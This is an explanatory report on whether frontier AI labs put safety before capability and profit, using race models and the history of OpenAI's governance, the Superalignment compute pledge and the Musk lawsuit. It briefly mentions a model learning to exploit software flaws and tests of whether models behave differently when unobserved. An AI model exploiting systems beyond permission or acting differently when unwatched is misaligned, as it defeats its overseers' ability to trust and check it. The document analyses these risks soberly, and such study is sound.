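# Should AI companies put safety first? What lab leaders argue and what their companies do

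## What it means for an AI company to put safety first

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and their leaders disagree about whether making those systems safe should come before making them more capable and selling them. Many of the most prominent warnings of disaster come from the people building the systems. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

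People in the field call these companies labs. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. Google DeepMind, the AI unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, makes the Gemini models. In August 2026, Demis Hassabis stepped down as its chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over its daily operations (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Mark Zuckerberg heads Meta, which owns Facebook and trains its own models. Elon Musk leads xAI, the maker of Grok.

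A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, and its capabilities are whatever it can do, including things nobody wants it to do. For example, in April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos, then unreleased, had taught itself to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Alignment means getting a model to pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. An aligned model would attack only the software it has permission to test. Safety is the wider aim of preventing serious harm from AI. It includes alignment, testing, security against theft, and safeguards against misuse, which are needed because a model that obeys its users will also obey criminals. Most labs set out their safety plans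 in a safety framework, a published policy that links levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards the lab must have in place. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from 2023.

Safety work and capability work overlap, which makes it hard to check whether a company puts safety first. Teaching models to follow instructions is alignment work, and it also made chatbots worth paying for. A coding assistant that deletes files its user told it to keep is both misaligned and a bad product, so a lab can count fixing it as either kind of work. Capability work can also help safety, since a stronger model may do more useful safety research. But customers have little reason to fund some safety work. Few will pay extra for a test of whether a model behaves differently when nothing suggests it is being observed, and none will pay for a product the lab withholds. The best evidence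 about a company's priorities therefore comes from cases where it had to give something up for safety.

### Four meanings of "top priority"

Putting safety first, read strictly, means choosing safety over profit whenever the two conflict. OpenAI is legally bound by roughly this rule. Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment from the company before agreeing not to oppose its 2025 restructuring. On safety and security issues, the directors of its for-profit arm will consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) puts the rule into the company's certificate of incorporation. Anthropic has a looser duty. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' interests against a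 stated public purpose, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains, so it can make trade-offs that OpenAI's rule forbids.

These texts are public, but OpenAI's rule leaves room for interpretation in two places. It applies only once someone has classified a matter as a safety issue. A director could also argue in good faith that a delay harms the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) benefits all of humanity.

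A release gate is narrower. It is a rule that the lab may not train a model further, use it or release it until it passes stated safety tests. The lab doesn't have to rank safety against profit in general, but somebody must be able to stop a particular product. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit parent has that power, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Outsiders can ask whether a lab wrote its thresholds before it saw the test results, who can waive them, and whether the gate has ever held back a product that was ready to sell. A gate that covers only release is incomplete, because the lab can still use the model internally, including to build the next one.

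Another test is how a lab divides its budget. A lab's main input is compute (chips, data centres and electricity), and compute used for one purpose is not available for others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes a baseline in which 50 percent of compute goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. These figures are not measurements of any company. If a lab published its actual shares of compute or staff, people could easily compare them across years, provided they agreed on what counts as safety research.

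Finally, a lab can pace itself, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. In Gan's scenario, three racing labs need 18 months to get from a model that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Halving the share of compute for capability research extends this to only 22.1 months, because the stock of computing power keeps doubling every six months whatever the lab decides. The three labs would do best at a common pace that takes 69 months, which by Gan's formula implies devoting less than 0.1% of compute to capability research.

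In Gan's model, limiting labs' pace reduces the risk of catastrophe far more than requiring a safety budget. Racing carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Making every lab devote 25 percent of its compute to safety lowers the chance to 53.6 percent, while holding every lab to the common pace lowers it to 4.1 percent. Gan took the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents his numbers as a scenario. The comparison also depends on his assumption that half of baseline safety learning comes with time and needs no dedicated compute, which favours waiting over devoting compute to safety.

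A company can satisfy one of these meanings and ignore another. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia as signatories of a voluntary agreement of September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories have since promised to form internal safety-monitoring teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for technical controls by the end of January 2027. The accord does not limit how fast they develop AI. Gan's model therefore predicts no slowdown from it, because each lab still gains as much as before from speeding up.

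### The basic arguments

The case for putting safety first starts from two features of a catastrophe: it cannot be undone, and most of the loss would fall on people outside the company. A lab that ships late may earn back the lost revenue the following year, and a lab that ships a faulty product can usually repair it, but after a catastrophe there may be nobody left to learn from the failure. Gan calls a version of the second problem the hazard externality: a lab gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. Even an agreement among all the labs would not fully solve this, since labs that maximise their joint payoff still leave out what everyone else stands to lose. Disclosure law has a similar gap. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company wrote at length about what could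 go wrong for shareholders but said little about the rest of the public. This is unsurprising, since a prospectus exists to inform investors, and Chakravorti wants a second document written for everyone else.

Opponents of putting safety first answer that delay also does harm. If AI speeds up medicine, some patients will die waiting for it. A great deal of money also depends on continued progress, and Axios ties roughly 40 percent of the American stock market to the AI story. Delay can even increase risk. Gan distinguishes the risk of having a model of a given strength in use, which builds up each month, from the risk of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. If nearly all the risk were of the first kind, and safety research made little progress in the meantime, a slower lab would just be exposed to it for longer. In his baseline, slowing down reduces risk because safety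 knowledge accumulates quickly enough to outweigh the longer exposure.

Another reply is that a careful company that falls behind loses its influence over how the technology develops, and a less careful one takes its place. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic as making a commercial version of this argument to investors, that its business will lose to rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors.

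Sceptics also say the risk may be overstated. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, so every estimate is a judgement, and Gan reports results for a 25 percent danger alongside the 75 percent. Somebody who thinks the risk is a small fraction of one percent will see giving safety precedence as a large and certain sacrifice to avoid a speculative harm.

### Two labs and one prize

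These arguments can be combined in a simple example in which two labs compete for a prize worth 10. If they move at the same speed, each has an even chance of winning, worth 5 in expectation. If only one races, it wins. Each lab that races adds a probability *p* of a disaster in which each lab loses *L*, whichever one caused it. If *p* is 0.02 and *L* is 50, each racing lab imposes an expected loss of *pL* = 1 on itself and the same on its rival.

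| | Lab B is careful | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A is careful | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −1, B gets 9 |
| Lab A races | A gets 9, B gets −1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

Lab A does better by racing whatever Lab B does. It gets 9 instead of 5 if B is careful, and 3 instead of −1 if B races. Racing always adds 5 to a lab's expected winnings, because it raises the lab's expected share of the prize from half to all or from nothing to half. It also always adds *pL* to the lab's expected losses, so a lab gains by racing whenever *pL* is below 5. The same reasoning applies to Lab B, so both race and get 3 each, although both would have got 5 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

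If *p* is 0.06, *pL* is 3, still below 5, so both labs race and each expects to end up with −1. Neither can do better by stopping alone, because a careful lab facing a racer expects −3. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches the same result with a fuller model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, firms race towards AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. A leader who warns of disaster, asks for regulation and keeps building can therefore be sincere, though the model can't show which leaders are.

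So far each lab has counted only its own loss. If *p* is again 0.02, a disaster causes a loss of 1,000 to society as a whole, and A's leader counts all of it, then racing carries an expected loss of 20 and still gains only 5, so A stays careful no matter what B does. With a social loss of 1,000, racing is acceptable only if *p* is below 0.005. The dispute over whether the risk is overstated therefore matters here, because two leaders who care equally about the public can disagree about racing if they estimate *p* differently.

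However, one leader's conscience has only a limited effect. If B still counts only its own loss of 50, B races and takes the whole prize. A's restraint halves the chance of disaster from 0.04 to 0.02, but A wins nothing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two profit-maximising firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, and only pacing is stable when it is high. In between, either can be stable. They note that pacing would be easier to sustain if both firms also weighed losses to society.

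Now suppose A can make racing less dangerous, say by developing safety methods that B copies. Anthropic's "race to the top" strategy rests on such a hope. If A stays out, the chance of disaster is 0.02, all of it from B. If A competes, each lab has a lower probability *q* of causing disaster, and the total is 2*q*. Competing makes the world safer only if *q* is below 0.01, so A must more than halve the danger per lab to outweigh the risk it adds by racing. At *q* = 0.005 the total falls to 0.01, and at *q* = 0.015 it rises to 0.03.

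A leader who counts both society's 1,000 and the prize comes out ahead by competing whenever *q* is below 0.0125. But competing raises the total danger once *q* is above the break-even point of 0.01, so between 0.01 and 0.0125 the leader comes out ahead only because of the prize. A leader in that range could sincerely describe the decision as a net good and still have made the world less safe.

In the example, racing is each lab's best choice whatever its rivals do, so it leaves out how rivals react to a careful lab. Real labs can choose intermediate speeds. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down when one firm convincingly commits to caution. Gan also finds that rivals slow down, but only partly, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule binding every lab. There is also a little evidence from experiments. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in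 an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind in a game chose the unsafe option more readily. This counts against trying to promote safety by staying in front, because even a careful leader leaves someone else behind, though company boards may behave differently from participants in an experiment.

Customers might also change the calculation. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which a team that skips precautions may be found out, and then earns nothing because nobody adopts its product. With that risk added to the two-lab example, where *p* = 0.02 and *L* = 50, racing against a careful rival is no longer worthwhile once the chance of exposure reaches 40 percent. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show that competition can cause premature release, but also that firms may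 hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments.

### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

The two-lab example resembles the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) but is simpler. The paper first appeared as a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and the journal *AI and Society* published it in 2016.

In this model, *n* teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so when *μ* is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures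 enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it also adds a chance *ε* of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), and if that number exceeds 1, teams choose full safety. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), which grows with the number of teams and the enmity between them.

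Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases where each team knows its own capability and where everybody knows everybody's. With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

In every row, the danger rises with the number of teams. The paper reports one exception, which occurs when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Adding teams then lowers the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team seldom beats a large field. Lower enmity reduces the risk in every case, and halving it cuts the 60 percent in the top row to 20 percent.

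The paper calls its result on information surprising. In its model, development is always safest when the teams don't know how capable any of them is. When capabilities are public, the leading team sets its level of safety by the size of its lead, and it cuts precautions to stay ahead if it sees a rival close behind.

The conclusions here depend heavily on several assumptions. One is that only the winner's safety matters, so a reckless team that loses does no harm, whereas in the two-lab example every racer adds danger. Another is that no team considers the loss to society. A third is that precautions only ever slow a team down, although safety and usefulness overlap in practice. A reader made this last point on *ai arms race*, a page of the discussion forum LessWrong, arguing that teams may need some kinds of safety to be effective at all.

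Later work has weakened the finding on information. According to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), rivals who learn each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. In that paper's model, public information is less risky than private information, except in races where a small lead nearly guarantees victory. Teams in the 2013 model choose their precautions once, so information can tell them only how close the race is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, firms keep watching each other, and information lets each see whether the other has really slowed down. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal capabilities, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. But two months earlier, in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh had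 found that when firms are moderately unsure whether a rival will ever stop, quicker detection can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first. Stopping early becomes sustainable again only when detection is very fast.

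## OpenAI's founding promises: the Charter, the board and the compute pledge

OpenAI's leaders worried early about a race to build powerful AI and tried to bind the company in advance. They made it a non-profit, so that no owner could demand a return, and gave its board the power to dismiss the chief executive. In a Charter, they promised to stop competing with a safer rival. In 2023 the company pledged a fifth of its computing power to one safety problem. By mid-2026 events had tested most of these commitments, and a California jury had heard testimony about several of them.

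### A company without owners

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself in December 2015 as a non-profit research company, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". A non-profit can earn money, but it has no owners to pay. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, later told the jury that a non-profit's directors must serve its mission and oversee the officers who run the organization. OpenAI's founders included Altman, Musk, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, who is now its president. They wanted a leading laboratory that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests.

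OpenAI's donors committed $1 billion, and it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction of this" over the next few years. By 2019 OpenAI had concluded that it needed billions of dollars for cloud computing, staff and supercomputers, so it set up a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit's control. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, and the non-profit would receive any returns above that.

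In 2023 OpenAI described the cap as a safety measure, because shareholders whose gains are limited have less reason to risk releasing something catastrophic. The two-lab example shows how this could work. With a prize of 10, racing adds 5 to a lab's expected winnings, so a lab whose expected loss from racing is 3 still races. If a cap cuts the prize to 4, racing adds only 2, and the same lab doesn't race. But a cap above what investors expect to earn changes nothing, and no cap reduces the other rewards of winning, such as influence.

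### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is normally a legal obligation to look after somebody else's interests, as a trustee does for a beneficiary. Humanity can't sue over a breach the way a beneficiary can, and American law leaves enforcement of a charity's purpose mainly to state attorneys general. The promise therefore had force only if OpenAI's directors or an attorney general chose to act on it.

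In the Charter's most unusual promise, OpenAI said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It feared that a race in the last stage of AGI development would leave no time for precautions. The Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

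This clause promises what Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman call zero enmity towards a careful rival. In their model, teams with zero enmity take every precaution. OpenAI also wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to reach the goal. The clause still applies when a lab has fallen behind, which is when participants in the race experiment described earlier chose the unsafe option more readily.

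But the clause applies only if OpenAI's own leaders concede that a rival is ahead, is careful enough to deserve help, and has a better than even chance of success. A lab that believes it is level or ahead has no obligation under the clause, so two closely matched labs could both keep competing. OpenAI also gave a reason to continue in the Charter, writing that it had to be at the cutting edge of capabilities to be effective because advocacy alone would not be enough.

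OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause. It came closest to joining a rival in November 2023, when the directors who had just fired Altman met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever confirmed the talks in court and said he was "not excited" about them, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The talks arose from a leadership crisis, and Sutskever did not link them to the Charter in his reported testimony.

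The clause may since have lapsed. Altman (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI's work in *Our principles* and did not repeat the clause. He expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is broader than the old promise, since no rival has to be ahead, but it is a forecast, and Altman names no condition that would trigger such a period. Euronews (2026) took the new text to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. However, the Charter was still on the company's website in June 2026, so the clause's status is unclear.

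Altman gave a reason for thinking differently about the race when he wrote on his blog, in a passage quoted by Euronews, that AGI has a "ring of power" which "makes people do crazy things". His remedy is to share the technology so widely that nobody holds the ring. A promise to stand aside makes most sense if one project is going to finish first and control the result. If many companies and users are to have the technology, a lab has no obvious point at which to stop. But wide sharing doesn't remove the worry behind the clause, because several labs can still rush to stay ahead of one another.

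### The firing and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's non-profit board fired Altman on 17 November 2023. It said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, a charge Olson (2026) recalls in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*. The board gave no examples and mentioned no dispute about safety, and Altman was back within five days.

Much of the detail about the directors' reasons emerged in 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Sutskever, then a director as well as chief scientist, testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. At the board's request, he had compiled a 52-page document with evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying". Tasha McCauley, another director, described lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior staff. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling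 us", she said, according to The Mendocino Voice. Helen Toner, who had also voted for the firing, described a pattern of behaviour with no single cause, Fortune (2026) reports.

None of them described a vote over whether a particular model was too dangerous. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the firing for OpenAI's new board. According to OpenAI's published summary, the firm concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a loss of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot check how the firm separated trust from safety.

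The separation is hard to maintain, because some of the alleged dishonesty concerned safety checks. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no". Musk's lawyer similarly alleged that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo, a November 2023 model, without a safety review and falsely said it needed none. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Shivon Zilis, a former director, recalled that the board "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released in 2022 "without any semblance of board communication".

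A board relies on its chief executive for much of what it knows about a model. If the board cannot trust what he says about a safety review, it cannot enforce any rule that depends on the review. So safety probably mattered indirectly to the firing, even if no director was trying to halt a specific release.

Several of these witnesses had interests of their own. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Murati and Sutskever run AI companies that could compete with OpenAI. But Sutskever also owned a stake in OpenAI that he valued at about $7 billion, so he had a financial reason not to damage it. Altman denied the charge. He called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person", spoke of "misunderstandings", and said "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

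### Why the board lost

The board had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive without asking investors, who had no vote on the matter. But OpenAI's value lay in its staff and Microsoft's computing power, and the board could not force the staff to stay or Microsoft to keep providing computing power. Microsoft proposed to hire Altman, Brockman and other employees into a new subsidiary. Many employees also held shares that would be worth little if the company collapsed, so on this question their interests were close to those of the investors.

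Murati's position shows how little the merits of the complaint mattered once this had started. Murati, who became interim chief executive when the board removed Altman, thought he had undermined her and set executives against one another. She still wanted him back, because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". McCauley testified that the directors were meanwhile hearing reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup".

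The board's duty was to humanity, so it did not strictly have to save the company. Under the Charter, OpenAI could fulfil its mission by helping somebody else succeed, and the talks with Anthropic suggest that the directors considered something like this. But if the staff had left for Microsoft, they would have continued the same work at an ordinary company, outside the control of any non-profit board, and the directors could have lost OpenAI without making anyone safer.

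The directors might have done better with more preparation. They had a long dossier but published none of it, and Murati pressed them for a fuller justification without getting one. Sutskever avoided the internet for most of that weekend and at first did not know of Microsoft's proposal. He later wrote that he "deeply regretted" his part in the firing, and he voted to reinstate Altman. With a public case and a successor whom the staff would accept, the board might have kept enough people to survive. A single episode can't settle whether any non-profit board could have won, but it shows that the power to dismiss a chief executive is much weaker when the staff would leave with him.

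Sutskever, McCauley and Toner all left the board. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried because their replacements did not have "the same kind of safety experience". Olson, a columnist, thinks that the new directors put more pressure on the company to deliver returns and that another sudden firing is unlikely. According to ABC7 News, Bret Taylor chairs both the company's board and the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that governs the company.

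The non-profit's safety committee can block a release, as described in the previous section. This power may be easier to use than the power to fire Altman, because holding back one model threatens fewer people's jobs and shares and so gives staff less reason to revolt. The committee still needs accurate reports from the managers whose product it is judging.

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, four months before the firing, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) explained that existing alignment methods rely on people to supervise a model's behaviour, and that people could not reliably supervise AI far smarter than themselves. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability,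 then run it on vast amounts of compute to solve the problem within four years.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, it broke up the team. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. All of them said the team never received anything close to that amount. It got a far smaller share in the company's quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team did publish an experiment in December 2023 in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

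Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse after the board crisis, when Sutskever stopped working at OpenAI and the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. All of them spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

Leike made much the same complaint in public. He resigned in May 2024, within days of Sutskever's departure, and wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes "struggling for compute". Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* quotes him as saying that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its "core priorities", until they reached "a breaking point". Goldman (2024) reports that in his last message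 to employees he asked them to change the company's culture and told them "I am counting on you".

Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and replied that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work as the stakes rose with each model. They favoured "a very tight feedback loop" and "rigorous testing". Kahn reads the reply as a shift towards testing the models under development and away from theoretical work on making much stronger ones safe. This is a real disagreement about method, and someone who thinks researchers learn most from existing systems could sincerely consider the Superalignment team a poor use of scarce chips. But OpenAI had argued the previous summer that existing methods would not carry over to superintelligence, and Altman and Brockman did not say what had become of the 20 percent.

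More safety researchers left that year. Fortune (2024) lists eight besides Sutskever and Leike, including the co-founder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust" in OpenAI's leaders and in their ability to handle AGI responsibly. OpenAI later dissolved Campbell's team too, which studied the risks of AGI and how ready the world was for them. It offered the members a chance to find other jobs in the company, but Campbell saw none in which she could continue the work, and left. Several of those who left OpenAI gave the same reason, and some risked a great deal of money by saying so. That gives the departures more weight than their number alone would, since people leave companies for many reasons.

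### Why nobody could check the pledge

Whether OpenAI broke its word depends partly on what the 20 percent meant. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate it. The source offered three possible schedules, and they differ enormously. Suppose the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work in a year. By May 2024, ten months into the pledge, OpenAI would have owed the following amounts:

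| Reading of the pledge | Units due in each of the four years | Units due by May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 16.7 |
| 5% every year | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.2 |
| Most of it in the last year | 1, 1, 1, 17 | 0.8 |

A team with 2 units would have received about an eighth of what it was owed under the most generous schedule and more than twice what it was owed under the least generous one. Under the least generous schedule, most of the compute would not have started to fall due until July 2026, more than two years after OpenAI broke up the team.

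OpenAI also left unclear who would receive the compute. It committed the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and expected many teams to contribute, so it could count chips used by any team whose work it classed as alignment. As the previous section explained, the same project can often be classed as either safety or capability work.

Even if OpenAI had kept its pledge in full, the promised compute would soon have been a small share of its total. The pledge covered a fifth of what OpenAI had secured "to date" in July 2023, so the amount stayed fixed while the total grew. Many readers probably took it to mean a lasting fifth of the company's resources. If the total doubled every six months, as Gan assumes for the labs in his scenario, the promised amount would be 5 percent of the total after a year and less than 0.1 percent after four years.

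Outsiders could not have settled any of this, because they didn't know how much compute OpenAI had or how the company divided it. The people who did know had strong reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI required departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back their vested shares if they criticised the company, and those who refused to sign would lose the shares anyway. After Vox reported these terms, Altman said he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He added that OpenAI had never used it and would change the paperwork. OpenAI could have made the pledge checkable by stating a number of chip-hours per quarter, defining which projects counted and letting an auditor see the records.

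The evidence that the team was short of compute is strong, since the anonymous accounts agree with Leike's signed one. The charge that OpenAI broke its promise is convincing if the promise is given its natural meaning, but the wording OpenAI chose also allows a reading so weak that the charge can't be proved.

### The for-profit conversion and the word "safely"

OpenAI completed its conversion in October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The capped-profit company became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The change removed the limit on investors' returns that OpenAI had presented two years earlier as protection against reckless releases. The non-profit kept control and a large stake, and the company accepted the safety duties that Delaware and California had negotiated.

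OpenAI argues that its mission costs more than donors will ever give. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports the argument that only a for-profit structure could pay for AI that is both safe and powerful. One of OpenAI's lawyers said in court that the non-profit's stake was worth an estimated $200 billion, and asked Schizer whether there was any part of its mission that OpenAI could not afford. Schizer replied that the non-profit could have had more money if its board had done its duty. In his view, it gave up significant value in deals with Microsoft and others without properly assessing what it got in return. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and his opinion assumed that they would prove the facts they had given him.

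Campbell accepted that commercial products need huge amounts of compute but said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". OpenAI had claimed in the Charter that it had to work at the cutting edge to have any influence, which would make the money part of the safety plan. But if a smaller laboratory could have done useful alignment research on other people's models, OpenAI gave up its founding structure for something the mission did not require.

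The company's descriptions of itself changed along with its structure. The founding announcement said that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", according to the copy in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), posted the same day. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words from OpenAI's website. The version now on that website ends at "as possible", without "safely".

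OpenAI made a more widely noticed edit to the mission statement that its non-profit must include in its annual tax filing. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the filings year by year. The 2023 version still described AI that safely benefits humanity. The 2024 version is a single sentence about ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", with no mention of safety or of freedom from the need for financial returns. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) links the deletion to the move to a for-profit structure.

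Altman has defended changes of position only in general terms. In *Our principles* he wrote that OpenAI must be ready to update its views as it learns, and he promised to be open about when, how and why its operating principles change. He did not mention the removal of "safely". OpenAI may simply have brought its tax filing into line with the wording it used elsewhere. The new sentence nearly matches the Charter's 2018 version of the mission, which did not contain "safely" either.

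The deletion of "safely" from OpenAI's filings is weak evidence about the company's priorities. The word was there during the years when the Superalignment team was asking for chips, and it did not help the team get them. The safety duties OpenAI accepted in 2025 are also more specific than that word.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later founded xAI, a competitor. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, alleging that they had betrayed OpenAI's non-profit mission. He asked the court to award $150 billion in damages to OpenAI's charitable arm, remove Altman and Brockman, and reverse the company's for-profit conversion. OpenAI called the suit an attempt to harm a rival.

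Musk presented himself at the trial as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it, through either a majority stake or a merger with his car company Tesla. Altman said Musk had also wanted that control to pass to his children when he died. Musk admitted that he had known of early discussions about a for-profit company, but said Altman had assured him OpenAI would remain a non-profit. Sutskever, who had tried to remove Altman, did not side with Musk on the structure, telling the court that "the mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure".

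The nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, Michigan Public (2026) reports. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed the case. OpenAI had argued that Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two years to sue for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal. The judge said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot", Fortune (2026) reports. Musk announced an appeal.

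Goldman (2026) points out in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had violated its non-profit structure. The jury also did not rule on whether Altman had lied to the board or skipped a safety review. The trial put sworn testimony on all these points into the public record, but it remains disputed. Because the case was decided on timing, it left open whether a donor who sues promptly could hold an AI company to its founding promises.

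## Calls for regulation and the charge of self-interest, 2023 to 2026

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee to regulate his own industry. He proposed a federal agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability and revoke the licence of any company that broke its safety standards. Two weeks later, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. According to the statement, mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

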